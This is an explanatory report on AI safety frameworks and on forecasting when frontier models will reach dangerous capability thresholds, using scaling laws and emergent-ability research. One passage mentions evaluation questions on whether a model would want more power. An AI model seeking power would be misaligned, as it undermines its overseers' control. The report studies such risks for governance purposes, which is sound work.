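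METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced, proposes a stricter design. Once a developer's models pass certain benchmark scores, the developer would run full tests whenever a model used four times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) as the last one tested, and at least every six months. The compute rule would catch a sudden large training run, and the six-month rule would catch improvements in post-training. Before each larger run, the developer would also write a "pre-scaleup safety case", arguing from test results and scaling laws that the new model won't cross any threshold for which safeguards are missing. A third party would have to approve the safety case before training could start.

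### Promises that came due

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to two levels of capability. OpenAI can't release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI can gain time at the High level by delaying release, but at the Critical level it has to predict that a model will cross the threshold or stop work when tests show that it has.

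Anthropic originally made a broader promise. In 2023 it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or the stronger safeguards were ready.

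Version 3, released in February 2026, ended that arrangement. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. For models that can automate AI research, for example, it recommends that developers protect model weights at roughly level 4 on RAND's security scale and guard against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Its own plan for such models includes ambitious security research, complete logs of AI development and published risk reports. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all its rivals with comparable models can make a strong case that theirs are safe but Anthropic has yet to match them.

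Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives the fullest defence of it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy implied that the company would then have to protect its weights, and perhaps its filters, against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models heavily enough to have a similar effect. So Anthropic planned backwards from a forecast, as the primer recommends, found that the safeguards would not be ready in time, and changed the commitment.

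Karnofsky also argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold would have forced the company to slow down, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. Karnofsky doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

A third argument concerns what Karnofsky calls the "grey zone", in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but can't convince anyone that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections, which include filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer adequately show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky fears that if one company paused alone in those conditions, outsiders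 would treat the pause as a false alarm.

Critics see the episode as confirmation that a company will rewrite its commitments when they start to constrain it. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions, and that it was meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, not to bring about a voluntary pause. There is some evidence that it had the intended effect. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with certain weapons, which took sustained cooperation between many departments. The new policy relies on public goals that are meant to be ambitious but achievable. One was to build an internal system at least as good at breaking the company's filters as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company set this goal in February 2026 with "moderate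 confidence" and a deadline of January 2027, and completed it in October. This is only one goal, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

This is a reasonable defence of the policy as a management tool, but Karnofsky largely concedes the point that matters to a regulator by saying he does not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Anthropic has since shown that it will stop for shorter periods. When it delayed pre-training in November 2026, it also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

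### A forecast as the trigger

Anthropic's current policy allows a forecast to trigger one of its thresholds, the one for automated AI research. That threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also be met if Anthropic observes "or expect[s]" AI capabilities improving at double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. In this second case, automation must plausibly account for much of the change, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

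Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the passage and notes that a day earlier Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the announcement concerns where the research is heading.

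The announcement somewhat supports Karnofsky's claim that companies report more honestly when a finding has milder consequences for them. A similar finding would have pushed Anthropic towards a pause under the old policy, but under the new one it mainly brings stricter rules on outside review of the company's risk reports, unless one of the two situations that call for a delay applies. The finding came early enough to be useful for planning, but it no longer obliges the company to have the strongest safeguards ready.

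### The dates the EU asks for

Under Measure 1.1 of the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs the Code must sort each major risk into tiers and describe the safeguards each tier would need. It must also give a written estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys or forecasts pooled with other companies. The company must justify the estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

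The company must settle this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a new model under the AI Act, and at least two weeks before release. The estimate can therefore be ready before pre-training starts or soon afterwards.

METR's earlier template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based on a draft of the Code, shows what an answer might look like. For each risk, a developer enters 10th, 50th and 90th percentile estimates of the number of months until its models reach the unacceptable tier, with a justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. For example, a developer that enters 5, 14 and 36 months for cyberattacks (invented figures) sees a 10% chance of reaching the tier within 5 months and a 50% chance within 14.

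Suppose the necessary safeguard takes nine months to build. The developer's own distribution gives a chance of more than 10% that the model will arrive before a safeguard started today is finished. That is well above the 4% break-even point in the earlier example, so with the same costs the developer should start at once. The regulator needs the full distribution to see this, because judging by the median alone, the developer could wait five months before starting.

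Measure 1.1 sets no standard of accuracy, and a company can honestly report a distant date by defining its next tier as something very remote. For example, much could go wrong between cyber tiers 2 and 3 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. A tier 2 model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help.

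Companies' published frameworks contain few estimates of when models will reach risk thresholds. Anthropic's policy gives no dates for reaching its thresholds, although the company handles some legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI's framework, which serves as its public summary for the Code, gives no dates for its risk tiers, and its table of contents has no entry for timelines. Google's rules on alert thresholds and response plans also give no dates, and its table of contents lists no section on forecasts. The estimates may well exist in the versions that go to the AI Office, because the Code asks companies to publish only summaries, and only as necessary. Outsiders can't back-test the estimates until someone publishes them. Karnofsky's remark about a "reasonable probability" within two years is one of the few public forecasts, but nobody can score it because it gives no numerical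 probability.

The AI Office may also struggle to judge the estimates it receives. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to follow frontier AI developments and work out what they meant. They recommended a foresight unit with strong technical staff.

### Vague thresholds and uncertain tests

A forecast needs a clear target, and many thresholds don't provide one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, describes the High threshold for cyberattacks as vague. The threshold depends on whether a model is "automating" attacks, but a model could make human hackers far more effective before it automated their work. Anthropic admits that its threshold for AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize", and revised it in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision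 made clear that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Before that, two forecasters could have given different dates only because they read the definition differently.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) accepts that companies' early thresholds left too much room for interpretation, and proposes pairing each one with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could realistically run within a year or so. For weapons advice, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If it succeeded, no practical test could offer further reassurance, and the developer should act as though the model might well have crossed the threshold. Tests that are easier to run would then be used to show that a model would fail the limit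 eval.

METR's eight-hour hacking threshold is even more precise, and easier to forecast. But METR warned in its earlier template that scores on cyber benchmarks do not map clearly onto real-world harm. A developer can therefore predict such a score accurately and still misjudge the danger.

Tests also cannot fully rule out a capability, as Karnofsky conceded in the primer. OpenAI has responded by treating some models as having crossed a threshold when it could not show that they had not. This is a good policy where the safeguard is a fairly light burden, as misuse filters are. It is much harder to sustain where the commitment requires a pause, since Anthropic's experience suggests that the doubt can last for many months.

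Most practical tests also depend on the assumption that easier abilities come before dangerous ones. Under METR's template for less advanced developers, testers look for tasks that seem necessary for the dangerous capability, then try to show that the model can't do them even with determined elicitation. If the tasks are necessary, a model that can't do them lacks the capability. But testers can be wrong about which tasks are necessary. They might assume, for instance, that a good laboratory adviser must be able to diagnose problems from photographs, when a model could get the same information by asking questions.

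An alert threshold also requires the easier ability to appear early enough to leave time for a response. Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about milder warning signs apply here, because a model eight times as capable as its predecessor would jump over a buffer of 2.8. Defenders of alert thresholds can reply that advising on a weapon takes many separate skills, which are unlikely to arrive together, and that developers can test a model several times during training. Under METR's 2025 template, developers run these tests each time effective compute doubles. Testing at smaller steps makes a warning harder to miss, but a warning during training leaves only weeks or months before the model is finished, which is too little time for the slowest safeguards.

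Faster research would make the problem worse. Karnofsky left some dangerous capabilities off the 2024 list because another capability could give early warning of them. For example, he treated automated AI research as an early warning of automated research in other fields. But automated AI research would also speed up progress towards everything else on the list. If it doubled the rate of progress, as Anthropic now expects, an ability that had doubled every four months would double every two. A developer testing every six months would then need an eightfold buffer instead of a 2.8-fold one, and would have to enlarge it before its next test.

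## Predicting a large model from small training runs

Developers extrapolate from small training runs mainly for commercial reasons, since a large run costs too much to repeat if the design turns out badly. These scaling analyses are also the most direct evidence developers could give a regulator who asks for a forecast. The method predicts loss very well, and it predicts scores on some familiar benchmarks fairly well. No company appears to have published such a forecast for a test of dangerous capabilities.

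### How the experiment works

The developer first fixes a recipe covering the architecture, the mixture of training text and the rules for adjusting other settings as models grow. It then trains a series of small models, often called a ladder, that differ only in number of parameters and amount of training text. It measures each one, fits a curve to the results, extends the curve to the planned large run and writes down a prediction. After training the large model, the developer can compare the prediction with the actual result.

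The more compute the large run uses relative to the small ones, the harder it is to predict its result. The timing of the prediction also matters, because a researcher who already knows the large model's result can try several curves and keep the one that fits.

Small runs take little compute, but they can mislead if the developer chooses their settings carelessly. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the loss of models with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no trend. With 64 a rough one appeared, and they needed 256 for an accurate forecast. Larger models are less sensitive to their settings, so careless tuning hurts the small models most and distorts the slope of the fitted curve. A regulator who receives a forecast should therefore ask how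 thoroughly the developer tuned the small runs.

### Predicting loss

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It is usually called the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test it:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss at the end of pre-training.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
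- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict language perfectly.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from limited training text.
- A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the small runs, along with E. The exponents a and b set how quickly more parameters or more text reduce the loss.

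Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives:

A/N^a = 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

B/D^b = 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. The small runs had also suggested that most large models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text, and it scored higher than Gopher on a wide range of benchmarks.

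The published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for about 240 of the runs from the colours of the dots in a chart and refitted the formula. They traced the error to the original team's excessive rounding of the published exponents and to a fitting program that stopped before it found the best values. The table applies the formula with each set of constants to Chinchilla and to an imaginary model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

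| Constants | E | Size term | Data term | Loss for Chinchilla | Loss with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Published, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 | 1.81 |
| Refitted | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The correction changes the prediction for Chinchilla itself by only about 2%, but the gap roughly doubles for the larger model, which is much further from the data. For that model, the published constants predict a loss slightly below the refitted E, the lowest loss any model could approach.

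The original team made a worse mistake in stating its uncertainty. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the team's range for the best split of compute between parameters and text was about 50 times too narrow, so anyone who planned around it would have been far too confident. They also found that a range that tight would have required some 600,000 training runs.

The general shape of the scaling law holds up well. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports a back-test in which curves were fitted only to the 221 Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion parameters, then used to predict the loss of the larger models. The average error was 1.34% for a power law and 0.79% for a more flexible curve. The choice of curve matters more in another family of models, where a formula without the E term, the constant that represents irreducible loss, predicted a loss 0.5 too low for a 12-billion-parameter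 model.

The most convincing way to test a forecast is to publish it before the training run. Marin, an open project for training language models, did this for its Delphi series. The forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of a 10^23 FLOP run and used 300 times less compute than the run itself, according to Marin's *About Delphi*. In 2026 Marin registered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a run that used the same amount of compute but a different architecture, in which the model uses only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters on each token. The final loss was lower than predicted, according to Liang (2026), *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. Someone planning safeguards around that forecast would have underestimated the model.

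### From loss to a test score

A regulator has little use for a loss of 1.94, so researchers usually add a second step. They first predict the model's loss on the correct answers to a benchmark, which measures how unlikely the model finds those answers. They then convert this loss into a score with an S-shaped curve:

Score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(k(L − M)))

The floor is the score from guessing and the ceiling is the best possible score. M is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets how steep the curve is. The curve is flat at both ends because weak models can only guess and strong models have few questions left to get right.

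Consider an invented example in which a test has four options per question, so the floor is 25% and the ceiling 100%. Fitting the curve to small models' results puts its midpoint, M, at a loss of 0.90 and its steepness, k, at 10. If the developer predicts a loss of 0.90 for the large model, the predicted score is 62.5%. If the loss turns out to be 0.85, the score is about 72%, so an error of 0.05 in the loss produces an error of about nine points in the score. Near the bottom of the curve, reducing the loss from 1.35 to 1.30 raises the score by only about half a point, so results from weak models give very little information about where the steep part begins.

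Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder still to predict because they also depend on the probability the model assigns to each wrong answer. Those probabilities change with scale much less regularly than the probability of the right answer (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*).

### The early tests: GPT-4, Llama 3 and OLMo

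The best-known tests of these methods date from 2023 and 2024 and concern models that are now far behind the leading ones. In a test described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of computer code from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any results from the run.

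OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. Leaving out the hardest problems matters more than that error, because the method needs small models that solve a problem at least occasionally, and the abilities that worry regulators are mostly ones that small models lack.

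Meta used the two-step method for its largest Llama 3 model (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Its small runs used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. The final run used 3.8 × 10^25, which is 3,800 times as much as the largest small run and well above the EU's threshold. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the forecast was only slightly too low. The forecast was easier because Meta fitted the S-shaped curve partly to its older Llama 2 models, which had used far more compute than the small runs. Meta also reported the result for only this benchmark.

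A broader test makes the Llama 3 result look less typical. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a ladder of 16 small models to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models, openly developed by the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The small models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on four amounts of text. Together they used less than 1% of the compute of the two target models. The table gives the error on each benchmark as a percentage of the true score.

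| Benchmark | Subject | Error, 7 billion | Error, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many fields | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| HellaSwag | How a described scene continues | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 10.6% | 7.8% |
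| ARC Easy | Easier school science | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 16.9% | 17.5% |

On four of the eight benchmarks, both predictions were within two percentage points of the true score. The average error over all eight was about four points. The forecasts were too low on both ARC benchmarks, and the error was largest on ARC Challenge, which Meta had forecast well. An error like that on a test of weapons knowledge would have given false reassurance. Meta may have done better because it had larger old models to draw on. If so, developers with a long series of earlier models should forecast better than newcomers.

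When Bhagia and colleagues used the loss on general web text instead of the loss on the correct answers, their error on ARC Challenge for the smaller target model fell from 16.9% to 1.4%, but their error on HellaSwag rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. They could tell which loss gave the better forecast for each benchmark only by checking against the finished models, which a developer can't do before training.

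They found that their forecasts tended to be poor for benchmarks on which a small model's results fluctuated near the end of its training. A developer can check for this warning sign before the large run, and could reasonably put a wider margin of error on the forecasts for those benchmarks.

### Better methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers at Apple questioned whether the second step is needed at all. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted scores directly to compute:

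−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions the model answers correctly, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, and C is the training compute. A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. If small models score 20% at 10^21 FLOP and 40% at 10^22 (invented figures), −ln(Q) falls from 1.61 to 0.92. Another tenfold increase in compute would reduce −ln(Q) by the same factor, to 0.52, for a predicted score of about 59%.

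Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for the two-step method with an S-shaped curve. They think the two-step method does worse because an error in the predicted loss grows when the second curve converts it into a score. Bhagia and colleagues, who forecast the scores of OLMo models, had found that the two-step method did better. Their own one-step formula missed by more than 30 points on average. The two teams used different formulas, and the OLMo forecasts extrapolated much further, up to about 200 times beyond the largest small run. Neither result shows which method would work better for a frontier model.

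Both methods struggle when small models score close to zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by giving the models help. In one version, a model sees the beginning of a worked solution before it answers. In another, it sees the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each word the small model writes. Scores rise smoothly as the help increases, and extra help has much the same effect as extra compute, so one formula can describe both. The researchers fit this formula to small models at every level of help, then predict the large model's score by setting the help to zero and the compute to the large model's level.

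Van Adrichem and colleagues back-tested the method on Marin's Delphi models with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 10^23 FLOP model solved 25.9% of them. Using hints from a stronger model and only models trained with at most a thousandth of that compute, they predicted its score to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP reduced that error by only one point. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The method is the most relevant advance for safety because it can predict abilities that small models do not yet have, and the researchers mention forecasting dangerous capabilities as a possible use.

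A different approach replaces the formula with a neural network. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the histories of publicly available training runs to learn how scores tend to develop. Its average error on 66 benchmarks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave those curves the model's true later loss. The network also gives a range for each prediction, and its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time. Reliable ranges are valuable to planners, and most of the other methods don't provide them.

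However, the network requires the first 20% of a run as input, so it cannot help decide whether to start one. In the invented calendar used earlier, its forecast would arrive about three and a half weeks into pre-training, roughly eight months before release. That would leave time to build misuse filters, but the partly trained weights would already need protection. Hu and colleagues also tested the network only on tasks with a fixed set of answers, which excludes tasks such as writing software or carrying out a cyberattack.

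### How far the evidence reaches

These results give good reason to trust a forecast when the large model follows the same recipe as the small ones, trains on the same data and faces a familiar kind of test. Changing the data can invalidate the forecast. When Krajewski and colleagues switched to general web text, their models' scores in mathematics and programming fell to the level of guessing, although many other scores still rose predictably with compute. Similarly, a developer who added research on viruses to the final run but not to the small runs could get a model with abilities that the small runs did not show. On some tasks, performance departs from the predicted curve even when the recipe stays the same.

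Post-training is a larger gap, since most of these forecasts concern models that have only been pre-trained. The OLMo forecasts stopped even earlier, before a final phase of pre-training on selected data. Meta's results suggest that the effect of such a phase is hard to extrapolate from small models. Adding mathematical text late in pre-training improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's results on GSM8K by 24%, but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model's. Van Adrichem and colleagues did predict scores for post-trained models, but from smaller members of the same families. Their work shows how size affects the results of a known post-training method, but is little help in predicting what a new method would add.

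Outsiders also have trouble checking companies' forecasts. OpenAI published its GPT-4 predictions together with the results and never disclosed the model's compute, so nobody else can repeat the calculation. Marin registers its forecasts, which is a much better practice, but its largest runs used about a hundredth of the compute that triggers the EU's notification duty. A leading developer could register a forecast in the same way without revealing its training recipe.

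OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before training future large models, and that it hoped others would too. It had made no such predictions about dangerous capabilities for GPT-4, and no leading developer appears to have published any since. The closest published work may be *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), which trained 255 small models and fitted curves to their results on a set of AI risk questions from Anthropic. Most of those questions test which answer a model prefers, for example whether it would want more power, rather than what it can do. The study trained each model with at most 10^20 FLOP and did not forecast the results of a frontier model.

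Even a willing developer would find it difficult to forecast dangerous capabilities. Tests of these capabilities often have few tasks, because each one is expensive to write and run. If a model succeeds half the time, chance alone typically shifts its score by about 2 percentage points on a test with 500 questions, but by about 8 on one with 40. Hints could help small models that score zero get some tasks right, but the hints would have to contain parts of a correct answer, so a laboratory would need to write out instructions for a weapon to make the forecast. Cybersecurity is a more promising place to start, because testers can use practice systems whose flaws and solutions are already known.

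## Where predictions from small runs fail

A developer can predict a model's loss to within one per cent and still badly misjudge what the model will be able to do. Sometimes the test's scoring hides small models' progress. In other cases the developer changes something between the small runs and the finished model, such as the training text or the amount of reinforcement learning, and the fitted curve no longer applies.

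### How scoring hides progress

Suppose a task has ten steps and the model has to get every one right. If its chance of success at each step is p, independent of the other steps, its chance of finishing the task is p^10.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

As a model's success rate at each step rises steadily, its score on a test that counts only finished tasks stays near zero at first and then climbs steeply. A small test can miss the early progress entirely. A model that succeeds at each step half the time finishes about one in a thousand ten-step tasks, so it would score zero on a 100-task test about nine times out of ten.

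Developers can foresee a rise in the score on multi-step tasks if they record success at each step, but a small error in the per-step success rate becomes a large one in the final score. If the forecast rate is 0.90 and the true rate could be anything from 0.88 to 0.92, the model might finish between 28% and 43% of 10-step tasks. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. Over 50 steps, an improvement from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the share of tasks completed from 8% to 61%. Real models can also notice a mistake and go back, so multiplying the per-step rates shows the rough shape of the curve but is too crude to calculate an actual score.

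### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance as models grew, then jumped. GPT-3 models could do almost no three-digit sums until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP scored no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did substantially better.

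The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training method might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later beat chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so GPT-3's score did not reflect a permanent limit.

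A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the scoring. As in the ten-step calculation, but with tokens in place of steps, a model gets credit for a sum only if every token of the answer is right. When they counted wrong tokens instead, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but wrote more questions, even the smallest models scored slightly above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first.

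Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss on the correct answers was falling while their scores stayed flat. But they could not use the loss to predict when the scores would start to rise. They also noted that many jumps occur on classification tasks, where the lack of partial credit explains little.

Finer scoring does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on two exam benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, under two continuous measures: the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. Like accuracy, both began to improve only after pre-training loss fell below a certain level. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*,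 also found jumps under a continuous measure on MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

Chance may explain some of the jumps that remain. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add numbers longer than any in training and a group that could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained one model at each size, as most do, could see either a smooth trend or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

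They found a similar split in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layers to random values 80 times and retrained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others scored at least as well as random guessing. The split remained when they measured loss. A model three times as large learned the format every time.

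An average is a poor forecast when the random seed can determine whether a run learns a skill. If 30% of runs at some size would learn the skill and score 60%, and the rest would score zero (invented figures), the average is 18%, a score that no run would get. The 30% chance is more useful to a planner, who can use it directly in the rule for deciding whether to prepare. But nobody can afford to train a frontier model hundreds of times, so it is unknown how much dangerous abilities depend on the seed.

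Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in a score is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, and that a finer measure often gives earlier warning. They said they were not claiming that models cannot have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues were right that the scores people actually use can jump without warning. Both points matter for safety because the harm is often all-or-nothing. For example, an attack that fails at the last step may do little damage. A developer should therefore track the finer measure, but still has to predict when the model will complete the whole task.

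### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

In 2024 Schaeffer and colleagues traced how the wrong answers on multiple-choice tests turn a predictable quantity into an unpredictable score. They used five families of models and twelve benchmarks, and followed each question through these steps:

1. The model gives the correct answer a certain log-probability, which is the loss with its sign reversed.
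2. Converting this to an ordinary probability gives the chance that the model would produce the answer out of all possible text.
3. Dividing by the total probability of the listed options gives the correct answer's share among them.
4. The model gets the question right if no other option has a larger share.

At each step, the researchers measured the correlation between training compute and the result on each question. A correlation of 1 would mean that more compute always gave a better result. On ARC Challenge, the harder school science test, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. The second step did not change the ranking of models. At the third step, which brings the wrong answers into the calculation, only about 40% of questions stayed above 0.75, and the fourth step lowered that share further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

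An invented example shows how a model can improve at the right answer and still lose the mark:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 4% | 8% |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong answer | 2% | 10% |
| Probability of the other two options together | 2% | 2% |
| Correct answer's share of the four options | 50% | 40% |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

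A larger model has learned what a plausible answer looks like, so it assigns more probability to both the correct answer and convincing wrong ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these probabilities tend to rise together, but that the probability on the wrong answers could vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability on the correct one.

Adding more questions doesn't solve this, because the shifts between wrong answers don't cancel out in the average. The Brier score smoothed out some of the jumps in the 2023 work, but it doesn't solve the problem either, because it also depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong answer on every question, but had not shown that such trends would extrapolate. A simpler remedy is to forecast the probability of the correct answer and report it alongside the score. This probability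 follows a more dependable trend but is harder to relate to a capability threshold.

### Trends that change with the set-up

Even a clear trend may not survive a change in how researchers measure it. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had studied in 2024. On 18 of them (39%), scores closely followed a straight line against loss once both were on a suitable scale. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss decreased, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to be useful, or showed no trend.

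The 39% is the share of tasks that fit one kind of line, so it does not mean that 61% of forecasts fail. The S-shaped curve in the two-step method can describe some sudden jumps that a straight line can't. Still, the result shows that a developer cannot assume a new test will scale smoothly just because a familiar one did.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text used to measure loss could reverse a conclusion. They compared the CoQA scores of models trained on two large collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. CoQA tests how well a model answers questions in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when it was measured on computer code.

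Small differences between studies also affected the results. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one team's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, where the questions had more answer options and other details differed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one team missed the trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues relied on models from only two earlier projects, and they accept that better methods may fix some of these problems. For now, a regulator comparing two developers' forecasts should check that both used the same questions and format and measured loss on the same text.

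Loss is a much better guide when the training text stays the same. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models and found that the pre-training data largely determined how loss on one kind of text related to loss on another. Model size and training settings made almost no difference, and models with very different architectures followed nearly the same curve when trained on the same data.

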